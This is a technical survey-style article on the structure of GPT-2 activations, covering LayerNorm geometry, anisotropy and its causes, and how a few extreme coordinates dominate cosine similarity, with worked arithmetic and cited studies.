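# Structure in the activations of GPT-2 style language models, and what it means for understanding and controlling them

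## What an activation is, and what would count as structure

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To compute these probabilities, GPT-2 keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer changes that list. The list at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. In the smallest GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers, so we can treat an activation as a point, or an arrow from zero, in a space of 768 dimensions.

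Activations from ordinary text are spread unevenly through that space. They are centered away from zero, a few of their entries have very large values, and those from similar texts tend to cluster. We can ask what structure there is, what the model does with it, and how it could help someone control the model, for instance by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others, because a pattern can be clear in the data but play no part in the computation.

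### One sentence through the model

Take the text "The sky is", an example from Jorgensen (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling the Activations of Language Models*, a master's thesis on GPT-2. The tokeniser splits it into three tokens out of a vocabulary of 50,257. The model then looks up two learned vectors for each token, one for the token's identity and one for its position in the text, and adds them:

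$$x_i^0 = E_{t_i} + P_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $x_i^0$ is its activation before any layer has run. Each layer $l$ then makes two additions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with the normalisation step LN written out, they are

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}\big(\text{LN}(x_1^{l-1}),\dots,\text{LN}(x_i^{l-1})\big)$$

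$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^{l}\big(\text{LN}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})\big)$$

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Each attention head $h$ computes a set of weights $a_{ij}$, which add up to 1 over the current token and the earlier ones, and outputs a weighted sum:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, \text{LN}(x_j), \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

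The query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ are linear functions of the normalised activations, and $d_h$ is the width of a head (64 in the smallest model, which has 12 heads per layer). Softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Because $j$ never exceeds $i$, the activation for "The" cannot depend on "sky", and the first token of any text can attend only to itself. The MLP is a two-layer network that processes each token separately. It expands the vector, usually to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the vector back to its original width.

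After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the activation of the final token, here "is", and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary entry:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{LN}(x_n^{L})\big)$$

The result is the probability of each possible next token.

Each layer adds to the activation rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream, and describes each layer as reading from it and writing back to it. In the smallest GPT-2, a token's final activation is the sum of 26 vectors: the two embeddings and the outputs of 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs. Elhage and colleagues also argued that, since every layer reads and writes through matrices, one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate the matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. By that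 argument, which ignores normalisation, no single coordinate should be special. This is partly why the few enormous coordinates in GPT-2 are puzzling.

Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and trained it in four sizes. The model names here are the customary ones, and the parameter counts are those OpenAI gave on release. The paper's own counts are slightly lower, so some later work still lists the smallest model at 117 million.

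| Model | Layers | Width of an activation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 124 million |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 355 million |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 774 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,558 million |

### What LayerNorm keeps

The normalisation step, LayerNorm, comes before every attention layer and every MLP, so it decides which parts of an activation can affect them. For an activation $x$ of width $d$ it computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the $d$ coordinates, and returns

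$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector with 1 in every place, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned gain and shift.

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) shows what the fraction does geometrically. The dot product of $x - \mu\mathbf{1}$ with $\mathbf{1}$ is $\sum_i x_i - d\mu = 0$, so subtracting the mean removes the part of the activation that points along $\mathbf{1}$. The length of what remains is $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2} = \sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, so dividing by $\sigma$ puts every activation on a sphere of radius exactly $\sqrt{d}$, which is 27.7 in GPT-2 small and 40 in GPT-2 XL. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) points out that the gain then stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. But the next operation is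 always linear and can absorb both the gain and the shift into its weights, so for most purposes we can treat the normalized activations as points on a sphere.

So tripling an activation, or adding 5 to every coordinate, leaves the next layer's input unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that guards against division by zero). The next layer mostly receives the activation's direction. Length still matters indirectly, because the stream itself keeps its length, and longer activations are harder to redirect. If a layer adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to the activation, an activation of length 50 turns by about 22 degrees, and one of length 200 by about 6.

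In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) measured how normalization changes the length and direction of activations in seven models, using a million tokens of Wikipedia. In GPT-2 XL, the average activation had length 237 and the longest 7,186. After the first LayerNorm in each layer, including its gain and shift, the average was 21 and the longest 37. LayerNorm also turned activations by about 30 degrees on average. Subtracting the mean accounts for only about 11 of those degrees, so most of the turn must come from the gain and shift.

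Jorgensen argued that subtracting the mean should barely matter, since it removes one direction out of hundreds. Gupta and colleagues found this to be right for six of their seven models, whose activations were already at about 90 degrees to $\mathbf{1}$. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at 101 degrees.

### Why a model of 2019

GPT-2 is long obsolete as a product, but researchers still use it because it is small, its weights are public, and so many people have already studied its internals. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) likens GPT-2 small to the guinea pigs and white mice of biology. A smaller model's activations also take less storage. Gupta and colleagues needed two terabytes to store the activations for their million tokens from GPT-2 XL, and about four for a model with 8 billion parameters.

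The same 2026 paper says that results from GPT-2 small carry over easily to most large models, which seems too confident. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that explain how models compute, includes GPT-2 small because it is so well studied, but warns that it may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. Llama models also differ from GPT-2 in design. They use RMSNorm, which rescales an activation without subtracting the mean, and they encode position by rotating queries and keys inside each attention head, whereas GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream. There is no obvious reason to expect a pattern that comes from GPT-2's position vectors to appear in Llama.

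Even two versions of GPT-2 can differ. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five copies that a Stanford group trained from different random starting points, on the task of working out who receives something in a sentence with two names. At one fixed threshold, the smallest sufficient set of attention heads contained four heads in OpenAI's model and two or three in the copies. The copies also differ from the original in their training text and in one detail of attention, so chance is not the only possible cause. Each later section therefore reports whether its finding holds in newer models.

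### Length, angle and principal components

Most measurements of activations come down to three tools. Length is the ordinary Euclidean one, $\lVert x\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It depends on where zero lies. If all activations share a displacement from zero (the offset), pairs tend to look more alike than they would if measured from the mean activation.

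A cosine between two vectors is hard to interpret without knowing what cosine two random vectors would have, which in high dimensions is usually close to zero. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first lies along one vector, its cosine with a second vector of length 1 in a random direction is the second vector's first coordinate. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages zero. The squares of the second vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is favoured, so each square averages $1/d$ and a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. This is 0.036 for GPT-2 small, 0.031 for medium, 0.028 for large and 0.025 for XL. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, about 95 per cent of random pairs lie between 86 and 94 degrees apart.

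By contrast, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found an average cosine of about 0.42 between real activations early in GPT-2 small, even after subtracting a learned central vector. That is nearly twelve times the typical chance value, although the corresponding angle of 65 degrees would ordinarily count as a loose resemblance.

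Principal components describe how a whole cloud of activations spreads. Subtract the average activation $m$ from each of $N$ activations and form the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} (x_k - m)(x_k - m)^\top$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction in which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. If activations varied equally in all 768 directions, each component would account for 0.13 per cent of the variance.

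Too few samples can make noise look structured. For 768 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the leading component has about four times the variance of the average component. Unusually long activations can also distort the picture, because variance depends on squared length. If one activation in a thousand is 30 times longer than the rest, it contributes almost as much variance as the other 999 together. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* reports that such vectors overshadow everything else in plots of GPT-2 and Llama, and often leaves out the first token of each text for that reason. It also doesn't subtract $m$ before plotting, so that zero stays at the origin. This is reasonable, but the leading component can then largely reflect the average activation.

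### Structure compared with what?

Structure, then, is a departure from a stated comparison. One picks a measurement, makes up vectors that share certain properties with real activations, and checks whether the real ones give a value that the made-up ones do not. The more the made-up vectors share, the more a remaining difference means. Four comparisons, roughly in order of strictness:

- Random directions. These have nothing in common with activations except the number of dimensions, and almost any measurement will show a difference.
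- Random directions matched in length, each one stretched to the length of a real activation. This matters wherever length enters the measurement, as it does in distances, in principal components, and in experiments that push an activation by a set amount.
- Vectors with shuffled coordinates. Write the activations as a table, one row per activation and one column per coordinate, and shuffle each column separately. Every coordinate keeps its exact values, extremes included, and only the relations between coordinates disappear.
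- Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance, $m + C^{1/2}z$ with $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. These reproduce the offset, the principal components and the correlation of every pair of coordinates. They do not reproduce clusters, curves, or a coordinate that is usually quiet and now and then huge.

The order is only rough. Shuffling preserves extreme values that a Gaussian does not reproduce, so a result driven by a few very large coordinates can pass the Gaussian comparison but fail the shuffled one.

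Whether the 101-degree angle in GPT-2 XL counts as structure depends on the comparison. A random direction would be at 90 degrees to $\mathbf{1}$, give or take 1.4, so the average activation is eight standard deviations away. Matching lengths doesn't change this, because an angle doesn't depend on length. But shuffled or Gaussian vectors would also be at about 101 degrees, because both keep the average activation, which is enough to produce the tilt. The tilt is real, but it comes from the offset and isn't evidence of further structure.

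Weak comparisons have misled researchers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that the approximation errors disturbed GPT-2's predictions far more than random changes of the same size, which seemed to reveal a serious fault in the method. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with random changes drawn to match the covariance of real activations. Most of the gap disappeared, though not equally at every layer.

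Lee and Heimersheim's paper also undercut one of Heimersheim's earlier results. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had pushed activations towards other real activations and towards Gaussian vectors with matched mean and covariance, and found that pushes towards real activations changed the output sooner. But the direction from $x$ to a target $y$ is $y - x$, which contains $-x$, so part of every push cancelled the original activation. When Lee and Heimersheim instead pushed along the difference between two unrelated vectors, real and Gaussian directions had nearly the same effect. The earlier difference therefore came from how the experiment used the Gaussian vectors, rather than from the vectors themselves.

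Giglemiani and colleagues provide better evidence that mean and covariance leave something out. They started from real activations and from Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance, and moved both towards random targets. The real activations could be moved further before the final layer changed much. This comparison is fairer because both sets of vectors include the cancelling term, but it doesn't identify the extra structure. Heimersheim and Mendel conceded that their own version of the experiment might show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

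## Measuring the offset that activations share

Average the activations at one layer over plenty of ordinary text, and the result is that layer's offset. In GPT-2 it is far from zero, so activations favour some directions over others. The usual name for this uneven spread is anisotropy, and the usual way to measure it goes like this:

1. Run the model on a sample of ordinary text and save every token's activation at one layer.
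2. Pick many random pairs of activations, preferably from different texts, and average their cosine similarities.
3. Average all the saved activations, and subtract the result from each of them.
4. Repeat step 2.

Step 2 doesn't actually require random pairs. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, scale each activation $x_i$ to a vector $\hat{x}_i$ of length 1 and use the identity

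$$\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(x_i,x_j) = \frac{\lVert\sum_i \hat{x}_i\rVert^2 - n}{n^2-n}$$

This equation covers every pair among $n$ activations without comparing them one by one, which allowed far larger samples than in earlier work. When $n$ is large, the right-hand side is nearly the squared length of the average $\hat{x}_i$. The average cosine therefore already measures the offset that activations share once they are all scaled to the same length.

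### Why an offset makes activations look alike

Suppose each activation is the offset $b$ plus independent noise $e_i$ that averages zero. The dot product of two activations is

$$x_i\cdot x_j = \lVert b\rVert^2 + b\cdot e_i + b\cdot e_j + e_i\cdot e_j$$

The last three terms average zero, which leaves $\lVert b\rVert^2$. By the same reasoning, the average squared length of an activation is $\lVert b\rVert^2 + s^2$, where $s^2$ is the average squared length of the noise. If activations don't differ much in length, then

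$$\text{average cosine} \approx \frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2 + s^2}$$

So the average cosine is roughly the offset's share of the squared length.

If an activation has a length of about 100, its squared length is about 10,000. If 6,000 of that comes from the offset and 4,000 from noise, the offset has a length of 77 and the noise 63. Two random activations then have a cosine of about 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees, even though they share only the offset. Subtracting the offset leaves only the noise. If the noise is spread evenly over the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the cosines average zero and are no larger than those between random directions.

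When activations differ in length, their average cosine can differ from the offset's share of their squared length. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, divide the length of the offset by the root-mean-square length of the activations and call the ratio $R$, so $R^2$ is exactly the offset's share of the squared length. If one activation in a thousand in the example above were 30 times longer than the others and pointed in an unrelated direction, $R^2$ would fall from 0.6 to about 0.32, because the long activation adds so much squared length. The average cosine would stay at about 0.6, because each activation counts equally whatever its length.

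Step 4 also can't show whether the centred activations are evenly spread. Subtracting the mean makes the activations sum to zero, so their pairwise dot products must average almost exactly zero too. If the centred activations all have the same length, the average cosine over $n$ of them is $-1/(n-1)$, however they are distributed. This holds even if half of them sit at one point and half at the opposite point. A near-zero average after centring therefore shows only that an offset caused the high similarity.

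Centring can also fail to bring the average cosine to zero. If 1 per cent of activations lie 3,000 away from all the others, they move the mean 30 away from the centre of the ordinary activations. Subtracting that mean gives the ordinary activations a new shared offset of length 30. If their noise is 63 long, as before, their average cosine is still about 0.18. This is one reason to look for separate groups first and centre each on its own mean.

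### The narrow cone in GPT-2

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports the best-known measurement. Ethayarajh used sentences from a set of semantic-similarity tests, kept words that occurred in at least five contexts, and compared 1,000 randomly chosen occurrences at each layer of GPT-2 small. The average cosine between their activations was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply until almost any two words had a cosine close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the activations occupy a narrow cone.

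"Cone" may not be the best word, because a round cloud of vectors far from zero also looks like a cone when viewed from zero. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu argued in *Too Much in Common* that the vectors have drifted in a common direction and don't form a narrow cone. The cone also isn't always narrow, since a typical activation in the worked example is 39 degrees from the offset.

Ethayarajh measured how similar two occurrences of the same word are by taking their cosine and subtracting the average cosine between random words. A baseline is needed because a cosine of 0.95 is not high if random words average 0.99. But with a baseline of 0.99, the adjusted similarity cannot exceed 0.01. Ethayarajh found that words in GPT-2's last layer were almost maximally context-specific, meaning that their adjusted similarity across contexts was close to zero. The high baseline made any other result nearly impossible.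 Subtracting the offset from the activations before computing the cosines avoids this problem.

Jorgensen extended the measurement to all four sizes of GPT-2 and to the outputs of individual attention and MLP layers, using text from an open replication of GPT-2's training data. The residual stream was off-centre at every layer of every model. In GPT-2 large and XL, the average cosine started small and grew over the first few layers, so the token embeddings cannot be the only source of the offset. In all four models it rose again in the last few layers. Attention outputs had a smaller offset than the residual stream at every layer, while MLP outputs showed one mainly in the penultimate layer.

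Jorgensen's average similarities for GPT-2 XL stay below 0.8 even at the end of the network, whereas Ethayarajh found near-perfect similarity in GPT-2 small. The two studies used different models and texts, and they may also have measured at different points. The final LayerNorm adds the same offset, its learned shift $\beta$, to every activation, so "the last layer" can mean the activations before or after this LayerNorm.

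The offset can also distort other measurements. Jorgensen warns that it will make a few principal components seem to reconstruct activations better than they should, and that a trend across layers may only reflect a growing or shrinking offset. The offset also interferes with steering, and the usual remedy is again to subtract it. A few enormous coordinates can also produce high cosines if they take similar values in every activation, in which case the offset exists but is concentrated in those coordinates.

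### Is GPT-2 even once you centre it?

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that activations do spread evenly within clusters. According to Jorgensen's summary of their results, activations in GPT-2 small form two clusters. Cai and colleagues moved the centre of each cluster to zero and found that activations in the same cluster then had an average cosine of about zero at most layers. The clusters don't correspond to two kinds of word, because a token in the smaller cluster often moved to the larger one when its context changed.

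In the same year, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, did much the same thing and came to the opposite conclusion about GPT-2. They grouped activations into $k$ clusters, centred each cluster, and used a different measure. For a direction $u$ of length 1, let

$$F(u) = \sum_i e^{u\cdot x_i}$$

and compute $F$ for every eigenvector of $X^\top X$, where $X$ is the table of activations. The score is the smallest $F$ divided by the largest. For a perfectly even cloud it would be close to 1.

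| Treatment | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |
| One mean subtracted | 2 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 3 clusters, each centred | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| 9 clusters, each centred | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.131 | 0.545 |
| 20 clusters, each centred | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.262 | 0.603 |

BERT and RoBERTa, two models that read text in both directions, become much more even. GPT-2's score also improves by more than a hundred orders of magnitude but remains very far from 1. Subtracting a single mean makes GPT-2's score worse.

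I think these two results are compatible because they come from measures of different properties. Average cosine ignores length, and its positive and negative values can cancel. In Rajaee and Pilehvar's plot of GPT-2 after centring, the activations stretch along a line on both sides of zero. The cosine is near 1 for two activations on the same side and near −1 for two on opposite sides, so the average is about zero. As the arithmetic above shows, centring almost guarantees a near-zero average, so Cai and colleagues' averages are weak evidence that GPT-2's clusters are even.

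A weakness of Rajaee and Pilehvar's score is that it depends exponentially on activation length. Dividing every activation by ten would raise GPT-2's score by more than a hundred orders of magnitude without changing the direction of any of them. A score of 10⁻¹⁷⁴ means that $F$ differs between two directions by a factor of about $e^{400}$. A single activation that reaches about 400 units further along one of those directions would be enough to produce this difference, and Gupta and colleagues found activations that long in GPT-2 XL. Rajaee and Pilehvar also found that on a sample containing only verbs, GPT-2 scored 0.00002 before any correction, about the same as BERT. The extremely small scores therefore probably come from a few unusual tokens, but they do show that GPT-2's centred activations are far from a round cloud.

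### Where the offset comes from

Gao and colleagues gave the first widely cited explanation in 2019, and it concerns rare tokens. Write $h$ for the final activation after LayerNorm and $e_i$ for token $i$'s row in the output matrix $W_U$. The model scores each token by $e_i\cdot h$. If the correct next token is $t$, the gradient of the training loss with respect to $e_i$ is

$$-(\delta_{it} - p_i)\,h$$

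where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave token $i$, and $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Training moves vectors against the gradient, so each step pulls the correct token's vector towards $h$ and pushes all the others away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so it gets pushed nearly every time. If the vectors $h$ have a direction in common, the rare tokens end up together on the opposite side of zero. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings, so the displacement also enters at the bottom of the model.

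*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out a gap in this argument. The probabilities add up to 1, so the pull on the correct token exactly balances the pushes on all the others, and under plain gradient descent the average embedding would never move. But language models are usually trained with Adam, which divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam magnifies their steps. The pushes and the pull then no longer balance, and the average embedding drifts.

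They tested this by training GPT-2-style models of 125 to 760 million parameters on 5 to 20 billion tokens. With ordinary Adam, the mean embedding vector was 0.63 to 0.82 times as long as a typical embedding. When they made Adam use the same scaling for every token, the ratio fell to between 0.01 and 0.03. In larger models with a more modern design, the same change reduced it from 0.40–0.45 to 0.03–0.14. This is good causal evidence about the embedding matrix, because they changed one thing and most of the offset went away. However, they didn't measure the hidden layers, and in GPT-2 large and XL most of the offset appears after the embeddings.

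Rare tokens can't fully explain the high average cosines between activations in the hidden layers. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured models that read characters or bytes, whose vocabularies have no long tail of rare words. All of them had high average cosines in at least one layer, and the purely character- and byte-based ones seemed to have even higher averages than the others. Speech models had averages of at least 0.2 at every layer. Image models varied, and two of the transformers had averages close to zero.

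Godey and colleagues suspect that attention causes the shared offset. Training favours sharp attention, where a head puts most of its weight on a few tokens, and this requires large differences between attention scores. In a BERT-style layer with untrained weights, adding a common vector to all inputs made attention sharper. During the training of a real BERT model, the average query and average key in a head drifted along the same line, in either the same or opposite directions.

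The idea is plausible, but an offset doesn't always sharpen attention. If all keys share a component, it adds the same amount to every score for a given query, which leaves the attention weights after softmax unchanged. A component that all queries share, however, can raise some keys' scores relative to others, whatever the current token is. GPT-2 also normalizes its activations before attention, so lengthening the offset has less effect there than in the BERT experiment.

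Godey and colleagues also checked whether layers with a longer average activation have higher cosines, and found no significant relation in GPT-2. I wouldn't count this against the offset explanation, because the cosines depend on the offset's share of the squared length, and the stream's total length changes from layer to layer.

Machina and Mercer dispute the view that every transformer must have the cone. Their counterexample is Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained for this kind of study. In the final layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the average cosine is 0.14. On the measure that Rajaee and Pilehvar used, the output embeddings of the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters scored between 0.73 and 0.82. Earlier work on other models found scores of at most 0.52.

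So a transformer can have little offset at its output. But in the middle layers of the Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, average cosines are high, and they drop sharply only in the last layer and the final LayerNorm. Pythia is therefore a weak counterexample for anyone who wants to read or change activations in the middle of a model.

Machina and Mercer suspect that Pythia's anisotropy is low because its input and output matrices are separate. Separate matrices may help, but they aren't enough, since the two smallest Pythia models have them and still end up strongly anisotropic. GPT-NeoX-20B also has them, and its design and training set are very similar to Pythia's, yet it is clearly more anisotropic than the large Pythia models.

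*Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) suggests that the shared offset might let the model represent how strongly a feature applies. LayerNorm discards length, so if an activation consisted only of a "loving" direction $f$, the next layer would receive the same input for $0.5f$ and $5f$. Adding an offset makes the two distinguishable. If $f$ has length 1 and the offset has length 10 and is at right angles to $f$, the activation's cosine with $f$ is 0.05 for $0.5f$ and 0.45 for $5f$.

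The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't require the offset. Real activations contain many things besides $f$, such as the identity of the token, and any of these would serve as the fixed reference. The offset might be more convenient because it is the same for every token. Jorgensen presents this as a guess, without an experiment. The Pythia results don't refute it, because Pythia's offset is in the middle layers, where a model would still need to compare strengths.

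A 2026 study by Cao and colleagues tracked the offset through the training of Qwen3-0.6B, a much newer model than GPT-2. The offset grew during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Early in training, both attention and MLP layers increased the offset's share. Later, the MLPs did most of the amplifying, while attention mostly changed the offset's direction. These results don't settle the cause, but they agree with Jorgensen's finding that layers after the embedding add to the offset. In GPT-2, however, the attention outputs had the more consistent offset.

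Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, tracked token embeddings across training checkpoints and found that frequent tokens stay closer to their own average positions than rare ones. The correlation between this distance and log-frequency was about −0.5 in Pythia and SmolLM2, but −0.2 and +0.1 in two sizes of EuroBERT. They also found unusually large gradients along the directions in which activations already vary, so training may reinforce existing unevenness. That could explain why anisotropy grows, but not why activations share an offset in the first place.

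Models also differ in how anisotropic they are. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the embeddings of six recent large models and found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. An explanation that treats the offset as an inevitable result of the transformer design would have to account for this difference.

I think that Adam's treatment of rare tokens causes most of the offset in the embedding matrix, and that the cause of the offset in the middle layers is still unresolved.

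### Does the offset do any harm?

The shared offset makes cosine similarity a less useful way to compare activations. Rajaee and Pilehvar used GPT-2's activations to judge how similar two sentences are, and measured the rank correlation between these judgments and human ratings. On one standard benchmark, the correlation was 0.25 with raw activations. Subtracting the mean and removing the leading principal components raised it to 0.56, and doing the same within clusters raised it to 0.62. The gain doesn't come from removing the offset alone, since they also removed several directions of variation.

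A shared offset can also cause numerical trouble. Adding the same vector to every output embedding adds the same amount to every token's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but can make the scores very large, and computers round large numbers more coarsely. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and measured how far the loss exceeded the loss at the best rate, on average. Without any countermeasure, the average excess was between 0.31 and 0.51. Re-centring the output embeddings after each step reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.06, mainly because training no longer broke down at high learning rates.

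Cao and colleagues found a similar problem when training with 4-bit numbers. The largest value in each block sets the scale for the whole block, and in the deep layers of the trained Qwen model the offset accounted for most of the largest values. Handling the offset separately cut the extra loss from 4-bit training to 1.19 per cent, compared with 2.05 per cent for NVIDIA's method.

There is much less evidence that the offset makes a normally trained model worse at predicting text. Machina and Mercer found that the smallest Pythia model got worse at various tasks as its embeddings became less even, but they found no real correlation in the models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's modified Adam removed nearly all of the embedding offset and lowered the loss of their GPT-2-style models by 0.03 to 0.06 at 20 billion tokens. In the 1.3- and 2.6-billion-parameter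 models, the modified Adam gave a slightly higher loss than ordinary Adam on the smaller training sets and an almost identical loss on sets four times as large. None of these experiments removed the offset from the middle layers, so they don't show whether the model uses it there.

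## Separating out extreme coordinates, the first token and position

Much of GPT-2's offset comes from a few coordinates with enormous values. The first token of a text also has a far longer activation than the other tokens, and every activation changes with its position in the text and with the layer. These patterns depend little on what the text is about, but each is strong enough to swamp a measurement of meaning.

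### A few coordinates dominate the cosine

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A coordinate's contribution to the average cosine is its term averaged over many random pairs. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed this for 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens in GPT-2 small. They then recomputed every cosine without the three coordinates that contributed most, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

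| Layer | Average cosine | Share from the top three coordinates | Variation explained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.48 | 16% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 64% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 74% | 68% |
| 11 | 0.64 | 81% | 35% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 97% | 23% |

In the last layer, a single coordinate accounts for 76 per cent of the average cosine similarity. Removing five coordinates lowered the average to 0.25 or less at every layer of all four transformers tested, so the narrow cone lies mostly along a few axes.

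Two extreme coordinates are enough to give otherwise unrelated activations a high cosine similarity. Suppose two coordinates always equal 50, while the other 766 vary independently around zero with a typical size of 1. An activation's squared length is then about 2 × 2,500 + 766 = 5,766. The dot product of two activations is about 5,000, because the contributions from the other 766 coordinates mostly cancel. The cosine similarity is therefore about 5,000/5,766, or 0.87.

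Subtracting the mean fixes this case, since the two coordinates never vary. Suppose instead that each coordinate flips between 50 and −50 from token to token. The average cosine is now about zero, so the activations look isotropic by the usual test. But the cosine between any two activations is about 0.87, 0 or −0.87, depending almost entirely on whether they have the same sign in each of the two coordinates. Subtracting the mean doesn't change this, because the mean is already zero.

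Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy is to standardise each coordinate, using its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over a large sample:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They tested standardising on four sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. It brought the cosines closer to the ratings at every layer of GPT-2. Subtracting only the mean did not help in the last layer, where the extreme coordinates vary a great deal. Removing leading principal components did not help there either, however many they removed. Earlier work had found that the late layers of such models barely reflect word similarity. After standardising, the late layers did about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent loss of meaning came from how similarity was measured.

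Standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, even those that hardly vary and may hold little besides noise. It also distorts directions, so a vector found in standardised activations needs converting before it is added to the model's activations. A shift of $\Delta z_i$ in a standardised coordinate corresponds to a shift of $\sigma_i\,\Delta z_i$ in the original coordinate.

### Whether the extreme coordinates matter to the model

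Two ways of switching these coordinates off have produced opposite results. Timkey and van Schijndel set the LayerNorm gain and shift for one coordinate to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2's last layer, doing this to the coordinates that dominate the cosine made almost no difference. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a survey by the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that setting the outliers themselves to zero has a large effect on the loss, but it gives no figures.

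The results may be compatible, because a coordinate can affect the model a lot through LayerNorm's standard deviation $\sigma$ while carrying no information about the text. Zeroing the gain and shift removes a coordinate after LayerNorm has computed $\sigma$ over the whole activation, whereas zeroing the coordinate in the residual stream also changes $\sigma$. In the earlier example, with the two large coordinates at 50 and −50, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{5{,}766/768}$, or about 2.7. Without them it is about 1, so the next layer receives the remaining coordinates 2.7 times larger.

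*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes the same problem in a method that predicts activations layer by layer, where a small relative error in an extreme coordinate disturbs all the others at the next step. It reports a handful of such coordinates in every transformer it examines, including Gemma-2 and Qwen-3, and singles out ten in GPT-2 small.

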